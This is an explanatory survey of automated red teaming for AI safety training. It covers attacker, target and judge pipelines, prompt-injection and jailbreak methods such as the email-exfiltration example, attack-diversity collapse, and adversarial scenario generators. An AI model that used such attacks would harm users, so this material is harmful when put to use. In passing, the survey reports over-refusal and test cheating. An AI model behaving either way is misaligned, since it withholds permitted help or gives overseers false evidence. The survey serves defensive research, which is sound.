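# Learned systems that find other AI systems' failures for safety training

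## The parts of an automated failure-finding pipeline

Automated red teaming uses one AI system to find inputs on which another behaves badly. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI defines red teaming more broadly as the structured exploration of a new system's risks, by people or by AI. Some developers stop at a list of failures, while others use the failures in training so that the next version of the system no longer shows them. The quality of the search matters a great deal to developers who train on the results, because training does not directly address failures that the search missed.

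An automated failure-finding pipeline has four parts. The *target* is the system whose failures the developer wants to find and remove. The *attacker* is a learned system that searches for inputs on which the target fails. The *judge* decides whether a response counts as a failure. The *repair step* is the change the developer then makes to the target or to the safeguards around it. Many papers call the target the "defender" or "victim", and some designs split the roles further. For instance, the loop in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) has a separate goal generator for the attacker. Its judge can be a language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier, depending on the kind of failure.

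### Language models and how they learn

The attacker and the target are usually both language models. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. These probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. The model produces a reply by randomly drawing one piece after another according to the probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next.

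Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples that the developer has chosen for a purpose. In the simplest form, each example contains an input and the reply the model should give. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a correct reply. A scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number called the reward, and the update makes high-reward outputs more probable. This works well for training an attacker because a judge can often tell whether an attack worked, even though nobody can write down the ideal attack in advance.

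Two kinds of attack come up throughout. With a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user usually hides an instruction in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the instruction diverts the model from the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account of how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models, points out that a model that never produces harmful content can still fall for injections. The injected instruction can request an ordinary action, such as forwarding an email, that is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

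### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads a user's mail, summarises it and can send replies. It is tested on fake mailboxes, each containing a made-up account number. The assistant is the target. The attacker is a second language model that tries to write an email that gets the assistant to send the account number to an outside address.

In the first round, the attacker writes 1,000 emails. The company puts each one in a different fake mailbox and asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The judge is a few lines of code that search the outgoing messages for the account number, and it finds a match for 12 of the emails. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for each of those 12 and 0 for each of the other 988. A reinforcement-learning update then makes the attacker more likely to write emails like those 12. After several rounds, 300 out of every 1,000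 emails work.

To repair the assistant, the company pairs each successful email with the behaviour it wanted, which is summarising the email without sending a message, and fine-tunes the assistant on the pairs. It then runs the attacker again and counts 5 successes in 1,000. The assistant may have learned to ignore instructions inside the mail it reads. Or it may have learned only to recognise this attacker's phrasing, in which case an attacker who writes differently would still succeed. Both would produce the same count, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling them apart.

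Shi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make Gemini email out private information. They built sets of 2,000 synthetic prompts, each with a conversation that contained its own fictional secret, such as a passport number. An automatic check counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the email-sending function with the secret in the body and the attacker's address as the recipient, not if it just printed the call as text.

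The assistant could also reach a low count easily by not sending any mail. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. OpenAI warns in *GPT‑Red* (2026), its announcement of an automated attacker, that a model can appear safer simply by refusing more or becoming less capable. Anthropic reported this trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

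One remedy is to put harmless cases next to the harmful ones in the training data. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave an AI agent the whole job of restoring safe behaviour to a small open model whose refusals had been removed. In one of the agent's training examples, the model declines to tell a client that an unstarted repair is finished, then writes an honest status update when the user asks for one.

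### Success per attempt and success per goal

Much of this literature reports attack success rate as its main result, but the term is ambiguous. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in some number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates reflect the share of goals, although the name suggests the share of attempts.

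The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, it rises from about 10% with ten attempts to 63% with 100 and 87% with 200, although the target is equally safe in all three cases.

Comparisons of jailbreak methods can be misleading when one method gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the second had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

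Simply repeating a harmful request can work as an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. In their main benchmark, a language-model judge counted no successes on these requests. When they drew 100 responses to each request, the same judge counted at least one success for half of the requests.

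Real attempts, however, are neither independent nor equally hard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for an attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 2.68% chance of success, the formula would give at least one success in practically all 40. Instead, some scenarios had repeated successes, while 13 had none in 200 attempts.

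Which count matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can write to the same mailbox every day needs to succeed only once, so the per-goal rate describes the danger. The per-attempt rate directly gives the expected damage when an attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 mailboxes. At 1% per attempt, that attacker can expect to get into about ten of them.

### The worst case, and why an attacker has to stand in for it

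A low count against one attacker is less than a developer would like. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the more ambitious goal its standard form while working on image classifiers. In the notation of the email example it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, x, a)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the target's parameters, *x* for a task drawn at random from those the target will be given, and *A* for the set of attacks the developer allows for. *L* is the loss, which is large when the target behaves badly. For each task, the formula takes the highest loss that any attack in *A* can cause. It then averages these losses over tasks and selects the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

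The guarantee this objective can give depends on *A*, the set of allowed attacks. For Mądry and colleagues, *A* held every image within a small distance of the original. For the assistant, it might hold every email of up to 100 words from an outside sender, who cannot change the user's own request. If a target reaches a loss near zero on this objective, even the worst attack in *A* has almost no effect on it. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside *A*.

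It also requires finding the input that maximizes the loss. For images, a decent approximation is to compute the direction in which the loss rises fastest, nudge the pixels that way and repeat. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that such methods were unlikely to find much worse inputs. They could not rule out isolated inputs with much higher losses. Text is much harder to search because swapping a word changes the loss in jumps, and a 100-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has around 10^470 possible versions.

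The pipeline therefore uses a learned attacker to estimate the maximum loss. The attacker finds damaging inputs, but not necessarily the most damaging ones, so the loss it achieves is only a lower bound on the true worst case. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, assuming the judge is right, but an unsuccessful search proves only that this attacker did not find one with this budget. Training the target against the attacker can reduce the lower bound substantially without changing the true maximum.

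The order of operations in the formula also matters. The attacker chooses each attack after the task is known, so the attack can fit the task. Shi and colleagues gave their attackers a harder job, in which one fixed injection had to work on average across many conversations whose secrets the attacker had never seen. They did this because an injection that works everywhere can be aimed at many users with little extra effort. But a target that withstands a general-purpose email may still fall to one that an adversary took the time to write for a single person.

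### What automation replaces, and what it does not

The alternative that takes the fewest resources is a fixed benchmark, which uses the same prewritten attacks on every new model. It is repeatable, but it does not adapt to the target. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on their static test set failed after small changes to the attack.

Human testers react to a model's answers and bring knowledge that no list of prompts contains, but they are slow to organise. According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its external campaigns, staff choose testers by expertise, decide which version of the model they may use, prepare interfaces and instructions, and afterwards sort the findings against company policy. Competitions also cost money. Kahn (2026) reported a prize pool of $300,000 in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

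Speed and volume are probably the bigger constraints. Google DeepMind's team found its first working injections against Gemini by hand, but manual testing could not keep up with the randomness of the model's outputs and the pace of new versions. Training requires even more attacks than testing. If a person needs ten minutes to write one malicious email, the 1,000 emails in the invented example's first round take about four working weeks, and a reinforcement-learning run needs many rounds. OpenAI says it built its attacker because human exercises produce valuable examples, but not in the quantity or variety that training requires.

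A deployment filter inspects traffic while the product is in use and doesn't change the target's parameters. Anthropic runs probes that look for injected instructions in material before the model acts on it, and in some products it also runs a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. With the probes on, the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 in the coding test fell from 2.68% of attempts to 0.39%, and the number of scenarios in which it succeeded fell from 27 to 11. The model itself is unchanged, so an attack that gets past the filter can still exploit the same weakness. Filtering combines easily with training the model, since a developer can use the failures an attacker finds to improve both the filter and the model.

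### Three designs

A *search-only* design produces a list of failures, and people decide what to do about them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set the early pattern, in which one model (the attacker) writes test questions, another (the target) answers them, and a classifier flags bad answers. The attacker may learn during the search, as long as the target stays fixed. For example, one of the two set-ups in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attackers against a fixed target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

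*Search followed by repair* adds a training update. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case from the company's web browser, whose built-in agent can click and type for the user. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning found a new class of injections. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and shipped it. Records of the attacks also helped the company identify fixes outside the model, for example in monitoring. The weakness of this design is that an attacker trained against the old version may be out of date as soon as the repair is finished. A low success rate against the new version is then weak evidence of robustness until the attacker is retrained.

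*Joint training* closes that gap by updating attacker and target together or in alternation, so each trains against the other's current version. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats this as a game between two language models, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, ran joint training on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge too. The other set-up in *Learning to Attack and Defend* is also joint, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the target. The attacker-only runs in that paper use only harmful goals, but the joint runs mix harmless ones into every batch because a target trained only on attacks could earn the top score by refusing everything.

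## How a learned attacker searches, and why its attacks grow alike

In all three designs, the quality of the attacker's search depends on its success rate per attempt and its *diversity*, meaning how much the attacks differ from one another. Both matter because the target may learn little more from a thousand successful attacks that all use one trick than from a handful, and even varied attacks give the developer nothing to repair if they all fail.

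Rewarding an attacker only for success tends to make its attacks less varied. Researchers encountered this problem as early as 2022 and have been working on it since.

### Early results with the Gopher chatbot

Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to look for questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot also built on Gopher. To judge the replies, they fine-tuned a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

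They compared four ways of writing the questions. In zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, without any training. Half a million of these questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. For few-shot generation, they added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, strongly favouring those whose replies had been most offensive. This raised the success rate and left diversity about the same. For supervised learning, they fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, which gave a similar success rate but less diversity.

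The fourth method was reinforcement learning. The researchers added a penalty for moving away from the attacker's starting point, to stop it from repeating a single question. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

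The broad search also exposed failures it was not designed to find. Perez and colleagues checked the replies to the zero-shot questions for text copied from Gopher's training data and found 1,709 cases, probably far more than half a million questions about invisibility would have exposed.

### What the reward does to the mix of attacks

The trade-off has an exact form. Let π₀(*a*) be the probability that the untrained attacker writes attack *a*, and π(*a*) the probability after training. *R*(*a*) is the average reward for that attack, which here is how often it succeeds. Training seeks the probabilities that maximise

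$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[R(a)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first term is average success. The second is the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is zero when the trained attacker matches the original, and it grows as the trained attacker concentrates on attacks that the original would rarely write. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best attacker under this objective is

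$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Giving a little more probability to attack *a* changes the objective at the rate *R*(*a*) − β(log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) + 1). At the maximum, this rate must be the same for all attacks, because otherwise moving probability from an attack with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the objective. So log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) equals *R*(*a*)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula above. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this maximiser is unique.

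Suppose an attacker has three styles of attack. It starts by using style A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Style A succeeds on 20% of attempts, B on 50% and C on 80%. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of using A, B and C by about 7, 148 and 2,981, then rescales them to add up to one.

| Attacker | Style A | Style B | Style C | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% | 9% | 1% | 23% |
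| β = 0.2 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 36% |
| β = 0.1 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 64% |
| β = 0.05 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 79% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises average success by 15 percentage points and nearly eliminates two of the three styles. Style A still works one time in five, so a real adversary could use it. But a developer who collected 1,000 attacks from the last attacker in the table would expect about 22 examples of style B and at most one of style A. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that maximising the reward with no penalty inevitably collapses the model's range of outputs.

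The formula leaves the ratio between two equally successful attacks unchanged, so it predicts less narrowing than researchers see. One reason is that it uses the true success rate of every attack, while a real attacker can learn only from the attacks it tries. In the example, the untrained attacker has a 45% chance of getting no success with style C in its first 100 attempts. If training reinforces style B in the meantime, style C can become even rarer before the attacker first succeeds with it.

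*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason. The model may be unable to learn the ideal mix. If so, training has to choose among imperfect attackers. Suppose a broad attacker succeeds 90% of the time with a KL of 2, and a narrow one succeeds 95% of the time with a KL of 6. At β = 0.1, the broad attacker scores 0.70 and the narrow one 0.35. At β = 0.01, the narrow attacker scores higher, 0.89 to 0.88. With a small enough β, any advantage in success outweighs any loss of variety.

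### Where the narrowing starts

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce a loss of diversity that *Learning to Attack and Defend* had reported in joint training. In each round, the attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Each attack received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the update compared it with the other 15 for the same request. If two of the 16 succeeded, each success got a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, regardless of how similar the two successes were.

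In all three runs, the attacks for a given request were 37% to 39% closer together after 24 updates than at the start. The first attack succeeded on at most 4% of test requests at the start and on 58% to 85% after the updates. Attacks that present the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% of successes in the first three rounds to 63% in the last three.

An attacker's attacks can grow alike even when the target doesn't change. In joint training, the target learns to refuse, so fewer attacks work, which could make the attacker's remaining attacks more alike. To test whether this explains the narrowing, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, froze the target in one run. That attacker narrowed sooner, keeping only 50% of its original spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% in joint training. After 24 updates, both had lost nearly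 half. The difference in timing could be chance, because there was only one run per condition and the two runs had already diverged before the target's first update.

The records suggest instead that the reward made the attacks grow alike. From the first round, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole, so each update pulled the attacker towards a narrower set. Over the first 12 rounds, new attacks that resembled an earlier success also worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. By the last few rounds, between 80% and 92% of attacks in these two runs began with the same four words. Halving the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller, slowed this narrowing but didn't stop it.

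### Paying the attacker for novelty

The best-known remedies date from 2024. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a bonus for attacks that differ from everything the attacker has written before. They measured difference by counting shared sequences of words and by comparing *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces from texts, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The bonus for an attack shrinks each time the attacker repeats it, which encourages the attacker to try something new. A separate entropy bonus rewards randomness in the attacker's output.

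Hong and colleagues also tested simpler fixes. None of the KL penalties they tried gave both high success and high diversity. Drawing words more randomly helped, but much less than the novelty bonus did. The entropy bonus on its own did little, probably because an attacker can earn it by choosing randomly among a few known attacks.

In some of the tests, the novelty bonus also raised the attacker's success rate. This fits the example of style C, where an attacker that explores is more likely to find a rare attack that works well. The method also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model that had produced none on a standard benchmark. But in most of the printed examples, the judge had scored a stilted refusal of a harmless question as toxic.

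Novelty bonuses are hard to keep working. *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from past ones encouraged variety at first but became less effective as training went on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that adding a diversity term in one set-up slightly reduced success on the kinds of attack goals used in training and raised it on other kinds. In the set-up that had performed best without the term, adding it made training collapse completely, and its authors could not explain why.

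A different approach changes the objective. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) used a method called a GFlowNet to train the attacker to write each attack with probability proportional to its reward. If the three styles in the example each stood for a single attack, the attacker would use them 13%, 33% and 53% of the time, whatever its starting habits. Average success would be 62%, close to the 64% at β = 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. It argues that reward maximisation causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

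*DiveR-CT* argues that proportional sampling gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. Proportional sampling also works on individual texts, so a trick with a thousand effective wordings would be sampled a thousand times as often as an equally good trick with only one. GFlowNets are also unstable to train, which *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) tries to fix. That paper found that fine-tuning a target on its more varied attacks gave the target broader protection, which is the main practical reason to care about diversity.

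### Keeping an archive of different attacks

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, did not train the attacker. They stored the best attacks in a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other, and kept one attack in each of the 100 cells. The search repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a stored attack at random, and pick a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
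2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit the new cell's category and style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the new attack to the target.
4. Have a judge compare the reply with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and keep whichever attack drew the more harmful reply.

A strong attack in one cell cannot replace a weaker one in another, so the search cannot collapse into a single cell. After 2,000 rounds against a small Llama 2 chat model, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked. Removing the similarity check in the second step raised this to 99%, but the same effective prompts then spread across many cells with small changes, so the grid was much less varied than its labels implied.

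Samvelyan and colleagues then used 1,200 of the attacks to repair the target. On 300 attacks collected earlier from separate runs of the same search, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the repaired model, 39% of the attacks in the new grid worked. The repair helped a great deal, but testing it only on the earlier attacks would have overstated its effect.

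The original grid keeps only one attack per cell, so it discards a second trick that falls under the same two labels. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every attack that passes a quality threshold. It still has a more basic limitation, because people choose the categories in advance and a style nobody thought of has no cell.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the search into two stages. First, a language model produces a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question that checks whether the target's reply meets it. Variety is easy to get at this stage because the goals do not have to work as attacks. Then reinforcement learning trains an attacker to achieve the goals.

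During training, the attacker makes five successive attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts included in the input. The reward for the first attempt depends on success and on how similar the attempt is to an example attack for that goal. For later attempts, the reward depends on success and on how much the attempt differs from the earlier ones. The researchers also penalised length, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look more diverse by adding irrelevant text. They multiplied the parts of the reward, so high scores on some parts could not make up for a near-zero score on another.

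The table gives their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks. The last column gives diversity calculated without the part of each embedding that reflects the goal.

| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
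| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker with separate goals and repeated attempts had a success rate 10 percentage points lower than the one trained for success only, but its attacks were about seven times as far apart. The separate goals contributed less to this than the design suggests. The jailbreak reward combined the goal check with a general score for harmful content, and the attackers mostly optimized for the general score. Those that made repeated attempts met their assigned goal only 3% of the time. In a separate prompt-injection test, where the goal check was the only measure of success, they met it in 35% to 42% of cases.

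Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found that those from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform, although their diversity score was four times that of attacks from the attacker trained only for success. They concluded that the field still needs better ways to measure diversity.

### A thousand rewordings or two tricks

An attacker that produces a thousand rewordings of the same trick has found one weakness, while an attacker that produces two attacks using different tricks has found two. The rewordings still help to keep the target from learning to resist just one phrasing. A developer wants several tricks and several wordings of each, so a useful measure of diversity has to distinguish new tricks from new wordings.

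Measures of shared wording can miss the growing similarity between attacks. In Tava's runs, most of the attacks came to share an opening, but the overlap in three-word sequences between attacks for the same request hardly changed. Two attacks can follow the same template and still have few three-word sequences in common.

Embedding distance handles paraphrases better but responds only weakly to a change of strategy. It is usually calculated as 1 minus cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in *CoFiBreak*, using one embedding model and one list of strategies. Pairs of attacks that made the same harmful request with the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. The average was 0.65 when only the strategy differed and 0.35 when only the request differed.

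At those averages, a thousand rewordings of one trick for one request have a diversity score of 0.28. Splitting the thousand evenly between two tricks raises the score only to 0.32, while using one trick on a thousand different requests raises it to 0.65. Raw embedding distance therefore mostly measures the topic of the request, and an attacker can score well by using one trick on many topics.

Beutel and colleagues and Song and colleagues both remove the topic from the embeddings, which makes the measure more useful, but it still mixes strategy with persona, format and length. In Tava's reproduction study, longer attacks tended to have embeddings that were closer together even before training, and the attacks got longer as training went on. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of diversity from 37–39% to 28–32%, so some of the apparent loss may come from length.

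The alternative is to label the strategies and count them, but this can also miss narrowing. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of seven attack families became more even during training, which looks like growing variety, while the attacks within each family became much more alike.

### Rewarding new strategies

Work from late 2026 directly rewards variety in strategy. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that attackers could satisfy the usual diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. The attackers' estimated coverage of an unseen family of attacks stopped growing during training.

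CoFiBreak, which attacks over several turns of conversation, gives the attacker two bonuses. A language model labels the strategies in each turn, and the first bonus rewards strategies that are rare among the attacker's other attempts at the same request. The second rewards distance between embeddings after removing the topic, so that the attacker varies how it carries out each strategy. Only attacks above a minimum level of effectiveness qualify for either bonus. When Song and colleagues dropped that condition, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the share of goals reached on the first attempt fell from 67% to 41%.

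The comparison used a separate list of 397 strategies and equal numbers of successful attacks, since an attacker with more successes would naturally cover more of the list. Against GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, CoFiBreak covered 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. The most effective strategies differed between these models, so an attacker that keeps using one strategy could make a model look safer than it is. Despite its greater variety, CoFiBreak reached fewer of its goals than SEMA did against GPT-5-mini on one of the two benchmarks.

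CoFiBreak's training reward uses a fixed list of strategies, so its strategy bonus cannot recognise a strategy that is not on the list. *PIPETTE* instead updates its list during the search. If the list never changed, the attacker could keep earning the novelty reward for one strategy missing from it. If each new list covered only the latest attacks, the attacker could return to old strategies once they had dropped off. *PIPETTE* therefore keeps earlier strategies on the list and adds a new one only if it differs enough from those already there.

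## Learned scenario generators and automated auditors

CoFiBreak's attacks run over several turns but consist only of what one user types. Some failures depend on much more than a user's messages. A self-driving car may brake too late because of how several other cars moved in the seconds before. A coding assistant can cheat on a test only if it has a codebase, a test it cannot pass and the ability to edit files. To find such failures, Anthropic writes whole simulated deployments in which a failure would plausibly do harm, and runs models inside them.

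A *scenario generator* is a learned system that builds such situations. Something like each situation must be possible where the target will work, and a good policy (a way of choosing actions) must be able to handle it. A lorry that appears out of thin air fails the first requirement, while one that swerves into the next car from a metre away fails only the second, because this happens on real roads but no driver could avoid the crash.

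### Why "make the target fail" leads to impossible scenes

Rewarding the attacker for every failure is reasonable in the email example, because the assistant can always ignore the instruction and write the summary. A scenario generator also controls the target's situation, so the generator can earn the same reward by leaving the target no good option.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that built mazes by placing a starting point, a goal and walls on a grid. The target learned to find the goal while seeing only the squares around itself. When the generator's reward was the target's score with the sign reversed, it built mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited its strength at first, then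 raised it over 300 rounds of training. Once the generator had its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

Any worst-case objective stops separating good targets from bad ones if the allowed scenes include one that nobody can solve, because every target then gets the same worst score. Training also suffers, because when every action ends in a crash, the crash carries no information about which action was better. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) states that driving policies trained on such scenes become overly cautious, or training collapses. An overly cautious policy that barely moves the car is similar to an assistant that refuses every request.

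### Scoring a scene by regret

Dennis and colleagues rewarded the generator for *regret* instead. For a scene *s*, regret is the best return that any policy could achieve in it, minus the return that the target achieves:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(s)=\max_{\pi} U(\pi,s)-U(\pi_{\text{target}},s)$$

Here *U* is the return, the total reward a policy collects in the scene, and π ranges over all policies. Three invented scenes show the difference between the two rewards.

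| Scene | Best achievable return | Target's return | Reward for "make the target fail" | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructive | 10 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

A generator rewarded for the target's failure earns the most by producing scenes that no policy could handle. Rewarding it for regret, the gap between the target's score and a better policy's, instead favors scenes the target can learn from, such as one where it scores 8 points less than a better policy would.

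The best achievable return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains the generator, the target and the second agent together. The generator builds a scene, and both agents try it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the target's average return. PAIRED rewards the generator and the second agent for raising this estimate, and the target for lowering it.

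If the return includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the second agent earns more in easier scenes, so the generator earns the highest reward for the easiest scene that the target still fails. Once the target learns to solve it, the generator has to build a harder one.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. If it also scores 2 in the instructive scene, the estimated regret is 0 instead of 8, and the generator gets no more reward for building that scene than for building an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues proved that the target has the smallest possible worst-case regret if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the second agent jointly play their best response. They also noted that such training may never converge.

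PAIRED helped, but the targets still failed often. The researchers tested the trained targets on human-designed mazes not used in training. On one called Labyrinth, targets trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against the "make the target fail" generator. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18% and 0%. Targets trained on randomly placed walls never solved either maze.

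### Dangerous traffic for testing and training

Some of the most developed scenario generators are for driving, because real crashes are too rare to rely on for testing. Drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic, and sometimes far more.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues shortened testing by training a generator to control the simulated cars around the one under test. Those cars mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous move, with a probability the generator had learned. Almost all driving is uneventful and gives the generator nothing to learn from, so the researchers trained it only on the critical moments. In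 one comparison, this meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps, while a generator trained on all of them did not improve.

Making crashes more common in testing would normally inflate the estimated crash rate. Feng and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each crash by its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability under the generator. If the generator produces a sequence of moves in one test in 100, and natural traffic produces it once in a million, each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash.

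In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives with the trained traffic, and in about 1.6 of every 10 million with natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. The method needed about 91,000 drives on average to reach a precision that took 190 million in natural traffic. The researchers also drove a real car around two test tracks while it reacted to simulated traffic.

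Tying every staged crash to how often such events happen on real roads is a strong check on realism. It requires a good model of natural traffic, which Feng and colleagues built from large driving datasets. They used the generator for testing and left training to later work.

*Adv-BMT* (2025), a scenario generator, can be used to train a driving policy in two ways. Open-loop training uses a fixed set of dangerous scenes built around the car's recorded path. In closed-loop training, the driving version of joint training, the generator attacks the current policy based on how it has recently driven. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) writes closed-loop training as the worst-case objective, restricted to "feasible adversarial environments", so the result depends on how the developer decides what is feasible.

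Mei and colleagues made that decision explicit. They define a scene as solvable if at least one policy can drive through it safely. Nobody can test every policy, so they used one expert driver, which fills the role of PAIRED's second agent but follows hand-written rules instead of learning. The expert has perfect perception and knows where the other cars will go. A scene counts as solvable if the expert finishes at least 85% of the route without a collision.

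The generator starts from a recorded nine-second scene and proposes 32 new paths for one nearby car. Before training the driving policy, Mei and colleagues ran the expert through the resulting scenes and fine-tuned the generator on pairs of paths to favor the solvable path over the unsolvable one. During training, the system picks a path based on how likely it is to cause a collision with the current policy and how plausible it is given the recorded traffic.

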